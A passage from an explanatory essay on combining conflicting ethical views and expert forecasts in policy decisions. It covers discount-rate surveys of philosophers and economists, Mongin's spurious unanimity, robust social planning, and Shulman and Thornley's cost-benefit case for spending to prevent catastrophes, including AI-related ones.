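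A switching point is only as reliable as the forecasts used to calculate it. If waiting ten years cut the risk to 6% instead of 5%, the switching point would fall to 0.29%, and the median expert would prefer waiting two years. Jones instead fixes δ and η and reports cutoffs for the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

A switching point in credence also depends on a common scale for the two views. If a year of a present person's life counts equally on both, waiting ten years instead of two gains 33 years of present welfare on the patient total view and loses 4.5 on the person-affecting view, which gives the switching point of 12% in the table. If the analyst sets the value of the future without the technology to 1 on both views, the switching point is 73%. She therefore has to report the scale with the figure.

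### What every view accepts

A ranking that includes only the comparisons every view agrees on is a partial ordering. The economist Amartya Sen defended such incomplete rankings, arguing that people can often agree that one option is worse than another without agreeing on which is best. Here all three views rank launching now below waiting two years, so the government can rule out an immediate launch without settling the ethical dispute.

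It then has to choose between two years and ten without help. The two options are unranked, not equally good, so tossing a coin has no special justification. A government can't avoid the choice by doing nothing, because developers may then launch at once, which is the only option that is worse than another on every view.

The result also depends on which views the analyst includes. At δ = 4%, launching now is slightly better than waiting two years, so adding one person with that view removes the only recommendation. The experts' answers for δ went up to 8%, so a rule requiring all of them to agree couldn't rank any of the three options. An analyst who leaves out the highest values should explain why.

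### How far philosophers and economists agree

Whether this approach is useful depends on how much people agree. Nesje and colleagues gave philosophers the same questions about public projects over at least 100 years that economists had answered in 2014. They found 46 philosophers with relevant publications, and 29 replied. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, the working paper behind the 2023 article, report these figures:

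| | Philosophers | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended r, mean | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Recommended r, median | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| δ, median | 0% | 0.5% |
| Share choosing δ = 0 | 64% | 25% |
| η, median | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Weight on justice rather than financial returns, mean | 78.5% | 61.5% |

All but one of the philosophers who gave a range would accept an r of 2%. When Nesje and colleagues put each discipline's median views into an updated version of DICE, the best policy kept warming to 1.5°C by 2100, with a carbon price in 2020 of just over $200 per ton of carbon dioxide.

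Only 15 of the 29 philosophers gave any figures, and some questions received just 10 answers. A statistical test found no difference between the rates philosophers and economists recommended, but with a sample this small it could easily miss one. The philosophers who gave no figures may be those who object most to the framework. Almost all the philosophers wrote comments, and many wanted a different ethical approach, whereas economists mostly suggested technical extensions to the standard one. One philosopher would set η at zero for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and at 1.5 for everything else.

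With growth of 1.6%, the philosophers' median δ and η imply an r of 2.08%, and the economists' imply 2.10%, because the philosophers' lower δ and higher η nearly cancel out. This is only an illustration, since about four-fifths of each group recommended a rate that differed from their own δ + ηg. In a catastrophe model, the difference in δ can lead to different choices. If waiting ten years cut the risk of extinction to 6%, the philosophers' median δ would favour waiting ten years and the economists' would favour waiting two.

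Ben Groom, who co-wrote the study, suggests in the University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations* that philosophers' views could "narrow the set of acceptable climate policies". The evidence supports this more modest use of the survey better than it supports treating 2% as a shared ethical conclusion.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Economists call the unanimity condition in Jackson and Yariv's theorem the Pareto principle. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that unanimous agreement carries no weight when people have conflicting reasons for it.

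In his example, a poor country with old traditions is offered a free bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour, and all its residents want it. Some expect the bridge to end a way of life they consider backward, and they would welcome that. Others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience.

Suppose the traditionalists value the upheaval at −10 and the convenience without upheaval at +5. They should support the bridge only if the chance of upheaval is below one-third. If the modernisers are right that upheaval is likely, the traditionalists' support is a mistake. The agreement would end once both groups accepted the same forecast.

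Mongin thinks the problem also arises without uncertainty. In a second version, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect and dislikes the second, while the other has the opposite preferences. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other, so again everyone supports the bridge. Mongin concludes that an observer can't endorse both sets of reasons and so can't rely on the agreement.

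His argument is stronger in the first version, where at least one group is wrong about the facts and may regret its choice. In the second, both groups would get what they expected and wanted, so refusing to build the bridge would disappoint both. The same is true of the mixed plan that Ann and Ben both supported because they discounted its gains and losses differently. A planner may have good reasons to reject that plan, but she can't claim to be protecting either of them from a mistake.

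The problem can remain even when people share beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who regard several probability estimates as plausible. Even if they accept the same set of estimates, people with conflicting tastes can reach the same verdict by relying on different ones. An analyst who gets everyone to accept the same range of forecasts therefore can't assume that their agreement about policy is genuine.

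Unanimous forecasts can mislead too. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then tells an observer that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone would think this only after drawing a white ball, since the other person's ball was probably black. The observer can infer that both balls were white, so the total is even. If the two had compared their answers first, they would have worked this out themselves. Forecasters should therefore exchange their reasons before an analyst combines their estimates.

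### When every expert may be wrong

One cautious response to conflicting forecasts is to prefer one policy to another only if it does better under every plausible belief. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) attributes a rule of this kind to Brunnermeier and colleagues (2014), who count every weighted average of people's beliefs as plausible. This rule cannot rank every pair of policies. Mudekereza seeks a complete ranking that still guards against the possibility that all the experts are wrong, and mentions their conflicting predictions about AI as an example.

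His planner imagines an adversary who can change the probabilities to make a policy turn out worse but pays a penalty for moving away from the experts' beliefs. Starting from a belief q, a policy with welfare u is worth

V(q) = min over p of [Eₚ(u) + λR(p‖q)] = −λ ln E_q[exp(−u/λ)]

Here E is the average under the probabilities in the subscript, R measures how far p is from q, and a smaller λ means the planner is more afraid of error. Suppose λ = 1 and a policy yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If one expert puts the chance of success at 90% and another puts it at 50%, the policy is worth 0.84 under the first belief and 0.38 under the second, an average of 0.61. Under the average belief, 70%, it is worth only 0.58.

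Mudekereza lets the planner choose the beliefs under which the best policy yields the most welfare. Because V curves in this way, the planner always chooses one person's belief rather than a mixture. That person's belief alone then settles the factual questions, although the planner still adds up everybody's utilities.

This is a strange way to be careful, because in the example she would choose the optimist. If she had to consider every mixture of the two beliefs, she would judge the policy by the worst case, the pessimist's 50%, so one expert would still determine the result.

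Averaging becomes possible again if people have sufficiently different tastes and the sets of beliefs they find plausible overlap. But if the planner has to use all the beliefs they share, the weights in her average generally change with the policy she is evaluating. The 2026 revision, retitled *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, attributes the impossibility to a combination of several requirements, so a planner can avoid it by dropping one.

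The theorem gives a reason to be cautious about averaged forecasts, such as a single probability of AI catastrophe. That reason is weaker for an analyst who expects the experts' errors to cancel out, as Freeman and Groom did when they recommended pooling growth forecasts. The theorem doesn't help with δ or population axiology, because the planner combines people's utilities using fixed weights, and somebody still has to choose the scale of those weights.

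### Counting only people alive today

Some policies need none of these methods because very different views support them for the same reason. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. A catastrophe would kill people who are alive now, which is bad on both the total view and a person-affecting view, so this agreement passes Mongin's test.

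They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate from published estimates, mainly Toby Ord's, that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a programme that would cost less than $400 billion and, in their judgement, cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

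That cut would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost with a cut of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

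Shulman and Thornley's figures also yield switching points. Counting only Americans alive today, the programme passes a cost-benefit test at any discount rate up to about 9.8%, while the highest rate any economist recommended in the 2014 survey was 10%. At 7%, it passes if it cuts the risk by at least 0.08 percentage points. They expect the AI measures to cost at most $10 billion, so those would pay for themselves if they cut the risk by about one in 50,000.

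The argument therefore avoids the disputes about δ over centuries and about the value of future lives. It still depends on how much the measures would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. To support their estimate, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which seems plausible but is a judgement.

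It also leaves open how much more a longtermist would spend. Shulman and Thornley argue that the extra money would achieve little, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and later ones overlap with them. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point. But on the total view, even a small further reduction can matter a great deal. With 10 trillion future lives at stake, as in Dana's case, cutting the risk by another hundredth of a percentage point saves a billion lives in expectation.

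Shulman and Thornley reply that no democracy would keep up a policy that placed extreme burdens on its citizens for such gains, and that longtermists should respect other people's preferences. They would let longtermists persuade the public instead. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. In one survey they cite, the share of people who considered extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences.

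Slowing AI down is harder to justify in this way than funding safety research, because people alive now could lose cures and other benefits while they wait. In the example of the technology that doubles welfare, their interests support a two-year delay. Whether to wait another eight years depends on how much the lives of future people count.
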